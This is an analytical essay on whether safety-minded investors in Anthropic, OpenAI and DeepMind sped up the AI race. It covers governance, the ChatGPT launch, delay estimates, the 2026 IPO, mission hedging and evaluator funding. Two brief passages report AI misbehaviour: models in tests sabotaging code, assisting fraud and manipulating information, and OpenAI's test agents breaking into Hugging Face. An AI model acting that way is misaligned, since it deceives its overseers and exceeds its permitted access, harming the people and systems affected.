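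Investors who cannot vote can still have power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft had no vote, but it could offer OpenAI's employees jobs and computing power. Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $110 billion with Amazon and $111 billion with Google. Partners' online marketplaces, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to International Business Times. Tallinn has no comparable source of influence, so he has less power than Amazon under a rule that denies all investors a vote.

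The case also depends on the founders staying careful. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when "the question of public benefit becomes costly". If the founders are still careful then, the early investors lose nothing by having no votes. Otherwise, the trust is the only body inside the company with the power to resist the founders, and they can obstruct it through the seventh seat.

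The structure also undermines Tallinn's stated reason for investing. He wanted to take the place of investors who didn't care about safety, but it makes little difference whose money a company takes if none of its investors can tell it what to do.

The early investors could still have done some good if people who shared their fears had ended up overseeing the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in Donald Trump's White House. Both may oversee the company carefully, but unlike Muehlhauser, neither made a career of worrying about AI.

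## Did the money mainly speed up the race?

Critics say that safety-motivated investors' money did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. They describe the industry as a race, in which each developer moves faster or takes less care because rivals may get ahead. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took early money from people who feared AI, and each became another competitor. Each trained researchers who could later leave to start or join a rival. Each also gave much larger investors a company worth investing in, and their billions paid for computing power that no philanthropist worried about AI could have financed.

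If the critics are right, an investor's influence inside one company could hardly make up for the damage, because a race puts pressure on every company. Tallinn saw the problem when he funded Anthropic, which is why he called it "proliferation". According to Semafor, by 2023 he thought the companies were advancing so quickly that even conscientious ones could no longer keep AI under control.

The charge holds only if the companies spurred each other on and needed these investors' money to do it. There is good evidence that they spurred each other on. It is less clear how much they needed these investors' money, and this differs from company to company.

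### Fear of DeepMind

OpenAI's founders started it largely because they were afraid of Google and DeepMind. The earliest message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* dates from May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind. In it, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

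Tallinn used much the same reasoning when he said AI companies would get money from others if he stayed out. But anyone can use this reasoning. It justifies funding a careful company and also starting a competitor to that company if you trust yourself more.

Altman's first plan for OpenAI included a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. That group never formed. The rivalry with DeepMind began before OpenAI had announced itself. On the morning of the launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to salaries that had started at $175,000.

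Greg Brockman, another founder, had hoped a few weeks earlier that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group". By February 2016 Musk was telling Brockman to spend whatever it took on recruits, or DeepMind would beat them. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and Sutskever later described Musk as worried that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". Hassabis was one of the biggest themes in the documents from the 2026 trial, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

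In January 2016 Hassabis warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to give its technology away "may increase the risk to the world", in an email that Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces from the trial. Musk passed it on to Sutskever, who replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk agreed, and none of them suggested shutting OpenAI down.

DeepMind's existence helped bring about OpenAI, but this is little reason to blame Tallinn, because DeepMind probably didn't need his money. Without him, Google would very probably still have bought DeepMind, and Altman and Musk would have been just as frightened.

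Musk invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, tried and failed to stop its sale, and then financed a competitor. His stake didn't cause his fear of AI, since Hassabis had alarmed him before he invested. But funding a competitor is an obvious next step for a rich investor who bought a stake to restrain a company and found that he couldn't.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind also made it want more money. In October 2020 Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", according to Internal Tech Emails. Around the end of that year the Amodeis and their colleagues left OpenAI.

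Anthropic's founders had gained the experience they needed at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was vice president of research and pushed forward the language models that later became ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's grant had helped fund OpenAI, but the founders were already experienced researchers, and Google or another large company would gladly have hired them.

The grant may have mattered more for the people it attracted than for what it funded. When a donor known for worrying about AI joined OpenAI's board, researchers with the same worries could feel that OpenAI was a respectable place to work. One defender of the grant has guessed that people with these worries at OpenAI brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. He thought that few of them were there because of the grant, and that their presence was probably good on balance. If his guess is right and even a small part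 of that speed-up was due to the grant, it would far outweigh anything the $30 million bought directly.

Anthropic's founding probably did little to speed up AI at first. It may even have slowed OpenAI, which lost some of its most senior researchers, who would otherwise have kept building larger models there. The founding sped up AI more once OpenAI had replaced them and there were two well-funded teams instead of one.

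The number of competitors could have fallen again. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that after OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership, then moved on to other ideas. Many OpenAI employees were furious when they found out about the proposal.

### Did a rumour about Anthropic hasten ChatGPT?

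The clearest case of one company making another hurry is the release of ChatGPT. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that in mid-November 2022 Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. He told employees to release a rival quickly, and one of the four remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

OpenAI was heading towards a chatbot anyway. Some employees were building a "super-assistant", and John Schulman, one of the founders, was working separately on a chat interface. At one point OpenAI considered launching the assistant in March 2023 together with GPT-4, its next large model. If it had done so, ChatGPT would have appeared about three and a half months later.

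These are anonymous recollections from more than three years after the event, at a time when the two companies were openly feuding. But *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) had already described the same sudden order to release a chatbot within two weeks, and reported that OpenAI's executives feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out. The article appeared only two months after the launch, so the main point doesn't depend on memories the feud may have coloured.

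ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Google declared a "code red", and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. In AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West, who runs a research group on AI policy, called the result "a race to the bottom". She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them.

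It is harder to say how much faster AI itself advanced. OpenAI had been working on GPT-4 all year, so releasing ChatGPT early made Google and others react sooner but didn't make GPT-4 arrive sooner. Microsoft was already negotiating a larger investment in OpenAI, so some of the money would have come anyway. The rumour about Anthropic therefore brought the boom forward by at most three and a half months, and probably by less.

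Tallinn's 2021 funding round probably paid for much of the work on the first Claude, which Anthropic trained in early 2022. Anthropic then held Claude back, a decision Tallinn praised, but this did not slow OpenAI down, because Altman hurried once he heard that Claude existed. A careful company can make its rivals rush without releasing anything, because they react to what it might do next and it cannot easily convince them that it will wait.

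Since then the two companies have repeatedly changed course in response to each other. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later a powerful update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, led OpenAI to put more resources into its own programming tool, Codex. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and OpenAI announced a filing a week later.

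### How much of Anthropic's money came from its early backers?

Anthropic's early funding was small compared with what it later raised and spent. Its first two rounds raised $704 million. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so those rounds provided about 0.5% of the total. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure, and at that rate $704 million would have lasted about five weeks.

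But early money's share of the total is a poor measure of its effect. Anthropic earned just $41 million in revenue in 2023, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and had no product to sell before that. It could not have paid to train large models from its own earnings, and it had to train one before more cautious investors would take it seriously. Most of the $141.1 billion was still unspent by mid-2026, since Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash.

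The $704 million is better compared with what Anthropic had when it needed the money. According to *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026), Dario Amodei raised $1.1 billion from billionaires, enough for an early version of Claude. That figure probably includes Google's purchase of shares in late 2022, because the marketplace Forge counts Google's money in its totals for the first two rounds, and those totals add up to the same amount. If so, the $704 million from the first two rounds was nearly two-thirds of everything Anthropic raised before the venture capital firm Spark led its third round in May 2023.

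| The $704 million compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Anthropic had raised by June 2026 | $141.1 billion | 0.5% |
| Computing and infrastructure costs in 2025 | $7.3 billion | 10% |
| Everything raised before May 2023 | about $1.1 billion | 64% |

Larger investors followed. Anthropic announced at the time that Google, Salesforce's investment arm and others had joined Spark. Amazon has since invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. These total as much as $73 billion, about a hundred times what the first two rounds raised.

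The early investors don't deserve all the blame. Amazon and Google made their own decisions to invest, and without Anthropic they would have spent much of the money on AI elsewhere. Google already owned DeepMind, and Amazon could have backed a different company. Anthropic also needed its employees, cloud suppliers and later investors to grow, and blaming each of them for everything that followed would count the same harm several times. It is more useful to ask how much the early money sped things up.

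### A rough calculation of the delay

To answer that, one needs the counterfactual, what would have happened had the investors stayed out. A simple formula covers the main possibilities:

delay to the company = p × d + q × L

Here p is the chance that the company would still have raised its money, but d months late, and q is the chance that it would never have raised it. L is the loss in months if it never raised the money. L must be finite because other companies would eventually have done most of the same work.

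The delay to the most advanced AI is the delay to the company multiplied by s, the share of frontier progress that depends on the company. If s is 0.1, a ten-month delay to the company delays the most advanced AI by one month.

Suppose that Anthropic had a 70% chance of raising its money four months late and a 10% chance of never raising it, with a loss of 24 months. That leaves a 20% chance that other investors would have filled the round on time. Suppose also that s is 0.1. All of these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them:

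0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 2.8 + 2.4 = 5.2 months

0.1 × 5.2 = 0.52 months

On these assumptions, the investors brought the frontier forward by about half a month. The next table changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | p | d | q | L | s | Frontier brought forward by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.7 | 4 | 0.1 | 24 | 0.1 | half a month |
| Other investors were ready | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | – | 0.1 | about a day |
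| Other investors were scarce until late 2022 | 0.6 | 18 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.1 | 1.8 months |
| Starting example, but Anthropic matters more | 0.7 | 4 | 0.1 | 24 | 0.5 | 2.6 months |
| Scarce investors, and Anthropic matters more | 0.6 | 18 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.5 | 9 months |

Doubling L in the starting example adds only about a week. The result depends much more on how long Anthropic would have waited for other investors and on how much the frontier depends on Anthropic. A critic who believes the last row can reasonably say the investors did serious harm, because nine months is a lot of preparation time to lose. A loss of half a month is small enough that even modest safety benefits might outweigh it.

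The formula counts only Anthropic's own progress, so it also leaves out the effect on rivals. Suppose there was an 80% chance that, without these investors, the rumour about Claude would have reached Altman too late to bring ChatGPT forward by three and a half months, and that a quarter of that speed-up carried over to frontier AI progress. That adds 0.8 × 3.5 × 0.25 = 0.7 months, which is more than the total in the starting example. The argument that the money sped up the race is therefore strongest when it concerns what Anthropic made OpenAI and Google do.

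### Would others have paid?

Tallinn has argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. If he is right, the second row of the table is roughly correct, and his money made almost no difference to how fast AI developed.

He has a good case for DeepMind, because Thiel invested first. Most of the evidence on Anthropic is against him. Daniela Amodei recalled that in 2021 investors did not see AI as a "supersexy, exciting thing." Anthropic had no public product or revenue, and it wanted hundreds of millions of dollars.

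Anj Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, has said that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down, according to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026). Podcast Digest's summary of the same interview, *The Early Days of Anthropic*, adds that he had introduced Anthropic to these firms himself and that most asked what GPT-3 was, the OpenAI language model that had made the founders' reputation. The summary also says that Anthropic had hoped for $500 million and cut its target to $100 million.

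Midha benefits from a story in which almost everyone else missed the opportunity. The summary also wrongly credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with rescuing the first round, when Bankman-Fried led the second and Amazon invested later still. But if the target did fall that far, Tallinn can hardly have displaced another investor, because a company that can't raise as much as it wants has room for more investors.

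Anthropic might still have survived without him. According to the profile of Razavi, Amodei raised his money from billionaires quickly even though venture capitalists weren't interested. He might have found another billionaire within months, or started with a smaller round and a smaller model. Google bought its shares in late 2022, about 18 months after the first round, so the table uses 18 months for the case in which other investors were scarce. Even that may be too short, since Google was buying into a company that already had a working model.

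It is harder to argue that the second round displaced other investors' money, because nobody has named another investor who offered anything close to FTX and Alameda's $500 million in early 2022. Bankman-Fried may have sped up Anthropic more than Tallinn did because he supplied much more money. The true figure for Anthropic probably lies between the starting example and the row with scarce investors, which means between half a month and two months if s is 0.1.

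### How much does the frontier depend on one company?

There is no agreed way to estimate s. By November 2025, the lead in AI had changed hands so often that Quartz compared the race to musical chairs, with rivals matching breakthroughs within months. That suggests s is low, because if one company disappeared, the others would soon do what it would have done.

But rivals may match each other so quickly only because they are competing. Without Claude Code, OpenAI might have taken longer to put more people on Codex. In 2021 s was close to zero, or even negative if the founders would otherwise have sped up OpenAI, but by 2026 Anthropic was one of the companies that set the pace. A delay at the start would have mattered most if it had lasted until then, and it might not have. Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI after ChatGPT, and a company that started later might have caught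 up faster by copying what others had worked out.

Defenders of the investments can't pick whatever value of s suits them. If the frontier would have moved almost as fast without Anthropic, founding it did little harm, but a company with so little influence is also unlikely to make its rivals more careful. If Anthropic has enough influence to do that, it probably also has enough to make them hurry. The two effects needn't be equally strong, though, because rivals can copy a safety policy for little money, whereas matching a new model costs billions.

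### Did a careful company make its rivals more careful?

Rivals followed Anthropic's lead most clearly on safety policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models whose dangerous abilities reached set thresholds. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. None of the three had published such thresholds before September 2023.

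Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its international summit in November 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written similar policies anyway. But Anthropic had a full policy out first, which made it harder for the others to claim that one was impractical.

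Competition later weakened the safety policies that the companies had copied. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, also citing its competitors. The companies still publish thresholds and test results, which they didn't do before 2023, and outsiders can use them to criticise a release. The promises to stop, which were the part most likely to slow the race, have proved much less durable.

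The research is a better argument for Anthropic. Its tests have found AI models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and manipulating information, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). These findings are public, so governments and rivals can use them for free. Outside researchers could have found some of this by testing other companies' models, but studying what happens inside the most capable models requires access that companies rarely give them. It is as uncertain how much of this research would have happened without Anthropic as how fast AI would have advanced without it, since many of the same people might have done the research at OpenAI or DeepMind.

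In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the release of new capabilities, and later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Critics could fairly call that inconsistent, though he had asked for everyone to slow down together. If s is low, holding back one model would have lost Anthropic customers and barely slowed the frontier. But OpenAI and Google can make the same argument about their own models, so the race can continue even when the companies' leaders say they want it to slow down.

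## What happened when the stakes became worth billions?

The early investors became much richer on paper. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal, or about $1.5 trillion including shares it had promised but not yet issued, such as those owed to staff.

### The listing

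Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, then raised both the price and the number of shares on offer. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares to the public, and chip and cloud companies privately bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares. After the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares, the public offering had raised a record $93.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

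Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50. They closed the first day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Three sessions later they closed below $83 for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* attributed this to a wider fall in technology shares and doubts about whether the biggest AI companies would earn the profits investors expected. The price fell to $73.85 on 25 November, then recovered to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

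The IPO lock-up stops most existing shareholders from selling for up to 180 days, and the founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company for up to 365. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Together with directors, officers and consultants, they could immediately sell up to about 316 million shares, according to *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session* (Ali, 2026).

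### Tallinn's billions

Forbes estimated that Jaan Tallinn's shares, which cost him about $60 million, were worth $15.6 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. Ámbito explains that the 1.15% stake usually quoted alongside these figures is what he held after Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, when it was worth about $11.1 billion. Forbes's estimate implies about 188 million shares, which the table values at later prices.

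| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of 188 million shares | Multiple of $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $15.6 billion | 260 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $21.0 billion | 350 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $18.3 billion | 300 |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | $13.9 billion | 230 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $22.7 billion | 380 |

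All of this rests on an estimate, since Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* reports that neither Tallinn's exact stake in Anthropic nor any earlier sales are public. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) put his whole fortune at about €15.5 billion and noted that estimates of his Anthropic holding differ by billions of euros.

If Forbes is roughly right, Tallinn owns more than 0.5% and may have to wait until November 2027 to sell everything. In the week after the listing, CzechCrunch reported that he had not said what he would do with the money. Ámbito, summarising his interviews, says he wants influence over the companies he invests in and more money for research into the dangers of AI. That goes further than his 2023 remark that he had not invested to make money, though he may have found a use for the proceeds only after investing.

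According to CzechCrunch, he has reportedly given about $150 million to work on AI safety, biological threats and other dangers to humanity's survival. His Anthropic shares were worth about a hundred times that at the offer price, so his past giving is weak evidence of whether he could spend that much well.

### Moskovitz and Tuna give theirs away

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their shares to an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The New York Times called the move unusual and said the stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz had earlier supported the work of OpenAI's leaders, but had fallen out with them as OpenAI became more of a business.

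The transfer makes his call for Anthropic to slow down easier to trust. It probably also leaves more money for grants, because American charities can usually sell donated shares almost tax-free, while the couple would have owed capital gains tax.

But the nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's price rises. Outsiders can't tell what it will fund, whether it is free to sell, or whether it will pay people whose job is to judge Anthropic. The couple could have avoided that last problem by selling the shares and donating the cash, but they would have given up most of the growth since early 2025, which could pay for a great deal of safety research. FTX's creditors, who were paid at $30 a share, show how much an early sale can cost.

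### Why a profit might do more good when AI moves fast

Such shares could be worth holding even if they gave the investor no influence over the company. If AI advances quickly, Anthropic's shares will probably be worth a lot, just when the world most needs money for safety work. If AI disappoints, the shares will do badly, but there will be less danger to spend money on. Some writers call this mission hedging, or mission-correlated investing. It works like insurance for the cause the investor cares about rather than for the investor's wealth.

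Suppose a donor has $10 million and will later give away whatever it becomes. There is a 25% chance that AI moves fast and a 75% chance that it moves slowly. An ordinary fund grows to $20 million either way. A stake in an AI company grows to $50 million if AI moves fast but is still worth only $10 million if it moves slowly. On average the two investments pay the same:

0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20

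Suppose a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good if AI moves fast as if it moves slowly. The good that $1 million does in the slow case is one unit.

| | AI moves fast (25%) | AI moves slowly (75%) | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done per $1 million | 3 units | 1 unit | |
| Ordinary fund | $20 million, 60 units | $20 million, 20 units | 30 units |
| AI stake | $50 million, 150 units | $10 million, 10 units | 45 units |

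The AI stake does half as much good again without making any more money on average. In general, the expected good is

E[R × V] = E[R] × E[V] + Cov(R, V)

where R is the payout, V is the good that each dollar does, and E means the average over the possible futures. The last term, the covariance, is positive when R and V tend to be high together. For the ordinary fund it is zero, because the payout never changes. For the AI stake it is 15 units, which is the whole of its advantage.

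The example assumes that money does three times as much good in the fast case as in the slow one. If it did only half as much good in the fast case, the AI stake would come out behind the fund, at 13.75 units against 17.5. There are reasons to expect money to do more good in the fast case. When AI is advancing quickly, there are more capable models to study, governments are more willing to listen, and mistakes matter more.

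There are also reasons to expect it to be lower. Training a researcher takes years, and money that arrives late can't make up for lost time. Other donors' AI shares will also have risen, so the best projects may already have all the funding they can use. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of money is about to reach the charities he cares about, his own dollars are worth more now. On that view, a stake that its owner cannot sell until late 2027 may pay out when money is no longer scarce.

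The more serious objection is that buying the stake may help to bring about the future it insures against. Suppose the harm done by a fast future is 10,000 units, as bad as losing everything that $10 billion of safety grants would achieve in the slow one. The AI stake's advantage was 15 units. If buying it makes the fast future more likely by only 0.15 percentage points, the advantage disappears:

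0.0015 × 10,000 = 15

Someone who believes that fast AI development could end civilisation would estimate the harm to be far greater, so an even smaller effect on its speed would make the investment a mistake.

How much a purchase speeds up AI development depends on who gets the money. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on Nasdaq today pays another shareholder, and the company receives nothing. The purchase may push up the share price, which makes it a little cheaper for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares, but a small purchase has almost no effect. Tallinn bought new shares in 2021, when Anthropic had few other sources of money, so the objection fully applies to him. He could instead have bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which was already listed. Those shares also rose with the AI boom, and buying them would not have paid for anyone's first large model.

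Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz has said that he invested as a hedge. Hedging is therefore a poor defence of their 2021 investments, but it is a better reason to keep the shares now. Selling the shares on Nasdaq would not take money back from Anthropic, so whoever controls them need only consider whether their price will be high when safety work most needs funding.

The first weeks of trading give some reason to doubt that share prices will rise as AI becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's shares lost a third of their value between the opening trade and 25 November because investors were worried about profits, though AI had not become any less dangerous. Share prices follow what a company can earn, so a price war between developers could push them down while the models kept improving. A serious accident could also push them down, at a time when a donor would want to spend more.

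### How much money is waiting

Very little of this wealth has reached safety work so far. Tallinn does much of his giving through his Survival and Flourishing Fund, though not all of it is for AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organization had given away $7 billion in total and was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

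Those totals include every cause. About half of the 2026 money is one-off extra funding for global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other $1 billion or so also covers farm animals, research on disease and everything else Coefficient supports, so its spending on AI safety must be well below $1 billion a year.

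Anthropic's founders could soon dwarf both donors. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each holds about 240 million shares. Together they own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, less than the 14% that earlier estimates of Dario Amodei's stake implied. Four-fifths of their shares were worth about $112 billion at the offer price:

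0.8 × 7 × 240 million × $83 = $112 billion

In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the same pledges were worth $37.8 billion. If the founders gave away a tenth of the new sum each year, their annual giving would be more than five times what Coefficient expects to give to all its causes in 2026.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's staff would have about $370 billion between them for philanthropy. Spending a tenth of it a year would come to about $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, compared that yearly sum to four or five Gates Foundations, but added that it was less than a tenth of what Americans already give. The estimate assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public, which OpenAI now hopes to do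 in 2027.

Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Many employees who give will follow GiveWell or Coefficient, so much of their money may buy bed nets and children's vaccines. By March 2026 Anthropic's staff had also given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who supports AI safety regulation. The company itself had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates like him.

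Some of the money may never be donated. Several of Anthropic's leaders, and probably many of its staff, have signed a pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, but it isn't legally binding. David Callahan, editor of the website Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend towards "modest giving or inaction", especially early on, partly because they are busy. He still expected Anthropic's staff to follow through eventually. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, also thought most would keep their word. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient might become, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

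### When the critics' money comes from the company

One obvious use for this money would be to fund independent evaluators and critics, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, investigate accidents and argue for regulation. But if their funding comes from Anthropic shares, it will rise and fall with the success of a company they are supposed to judge.

An incident in July 2026 gave an early example of how this could work. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36.6 million the previous November, and Berger told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

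Most of Coefficient's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook shares, so this was not yet a case of an AI fortune funding scrutiny of AI. If anything, a funder with ties to Anthropic might have welcomed an embarrassing report on OpenAI. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding follows those valuations. It warns that if AI shares fall, the money for checking AI will shrink just when the case for checking is stronger.

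This is the same correlation that makes mission hedging attractive. The two views differ over why AI shares might fall. If they fall because AI has stalled, evaluators will have less to check and need less money. If they fall because of an accident, evaluators will need more money and get less. The sums can also change quickly. Between 25 November and 3 December 2026, the value of the shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away rose from about $99 billion to about $163 billion. The increase is about nine times everything Coefficient has ever given.

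A single evaluator has little direct financial reason to go easy on Anthropic. Suppose it receives $10 million a year from a donor whose whole fortune is in Anthropic shares, and the donor always gives the same fraction of that fortune. A report that cut the share price by 10% would cost the evaluator $1 million a year, and very few reports could lower the price that much. But losing the donor's goodwill would cost it the full $10 million a year.

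Donors can have influence without threatening anyone, because they choose whom to fund and tend to choose people whose views they find sensible. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may simply think her approach doesn't work. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expects donors from inside the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". If that is right, groups that want development to stop will get little of the new money, while groups that test models or write safety standards will get a lot.

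The same commenter warned that safety groups could lose public credibility by taking the money, since opponents could call them a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. This could happen even if donors influenced none of the groups' reports. None of the critics Transformer quotes cites a case of an evaluator softening a finding to please a donor, but the large donations have hardly begun.

Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 addresses part of the problem by calling for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and "could be a major source of donations" for the groups that might do the reviewing. A group that owns no Anthropic shares might still rely on donations that depend on the share price.

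METR has the clearest published safeguard. It refuses money from AI companies, from their executives and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy in March 2026 on gifts from these companies' employees.

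Transformer has a similar problem, which it discloses, in that Coefficient is its main funder. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses donations from AI companies and their staff.

Rules about direct gifts may not cover money given through pooled funds. Since late 2025 Coefficient has run funds that other donors can pay into, including one for AI safety. An Anthropic employee can give to such a fund without choosing who receives the money. This makes it harder for the donor to reward or punish a particular evaluator, but it also makes it harder to see where a grant came from. An evaluator that refuses gifts from Anthropic's executives may still have to decide whether it can accept a grant that Anthropic's staff partly funded.

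Berger responds to the charge of bias by saying that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the personal stakes in the companies' rivalry that others have. He also argues that somebody has to pay for this work. Governments move more slowly than AI, the public institutes that test AI have struggled to keep staff, and he said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He expects some of the people trained with philanthropic money to work for regulators later.

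That is a good reason to accept imperfect money for a while, but a weaker reason to rely on one funder's judgement. Coefficient acknowledged this in October 2025, when it conceded that it provided "a concentrated share" of the money for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. New donors can do that only if they make up their own minds. If Anthropic's staff give their money to Coefficient because they trust it, the budget for AI safety will grow enormously, but the number of people deciding how to spend it will barely change. Many of those people already share Anthropic's view of the problem.

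A donor could also make evaluators' funding steadier by selling AI shares as soon as the lock-up ends and setting aside several years of grants in cash. The donor would then lose the hedge, because cash won't grow if AI suddenly speeds up. The managers of the nonprofit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's shares have to make the same choice. Nobody outside knows who they are, so the evaluators who may one day depend on them can't ask what they have decided.

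## What should a safety-minded investor ask for today?

An investor's bargaining power depends on how badly the company needs the money. A start-up raising its first round may accept unusual conditions. A large private company such as OpenAI has no reason to grant them to anyone investing less than billions of dollars, and a listed company sells the same shares to everyone.

### New companies

The best-known AI start-ups of 2025 and 2026 did not need small investors either. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion more in 2025 from venture firms including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Greenoaks. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, in a round that Andreessen Horowitz led and the chipmaker Nvidia joined. Nvidia also led a $2 billion round for Reflection AI that October. Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta,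 and it raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

There is no public sign that any of these investors obtained safety terms. Safe Superintelligence's founders promised at its launch to protect safety from short-term commercial pressure, but nobody outside the company is known to have a right to enforce that promise. Thinking Machines reportedly gave Murati a board vote that outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. At its $12 billion valuation, $10 million would have bought less than 0.1% of the company.

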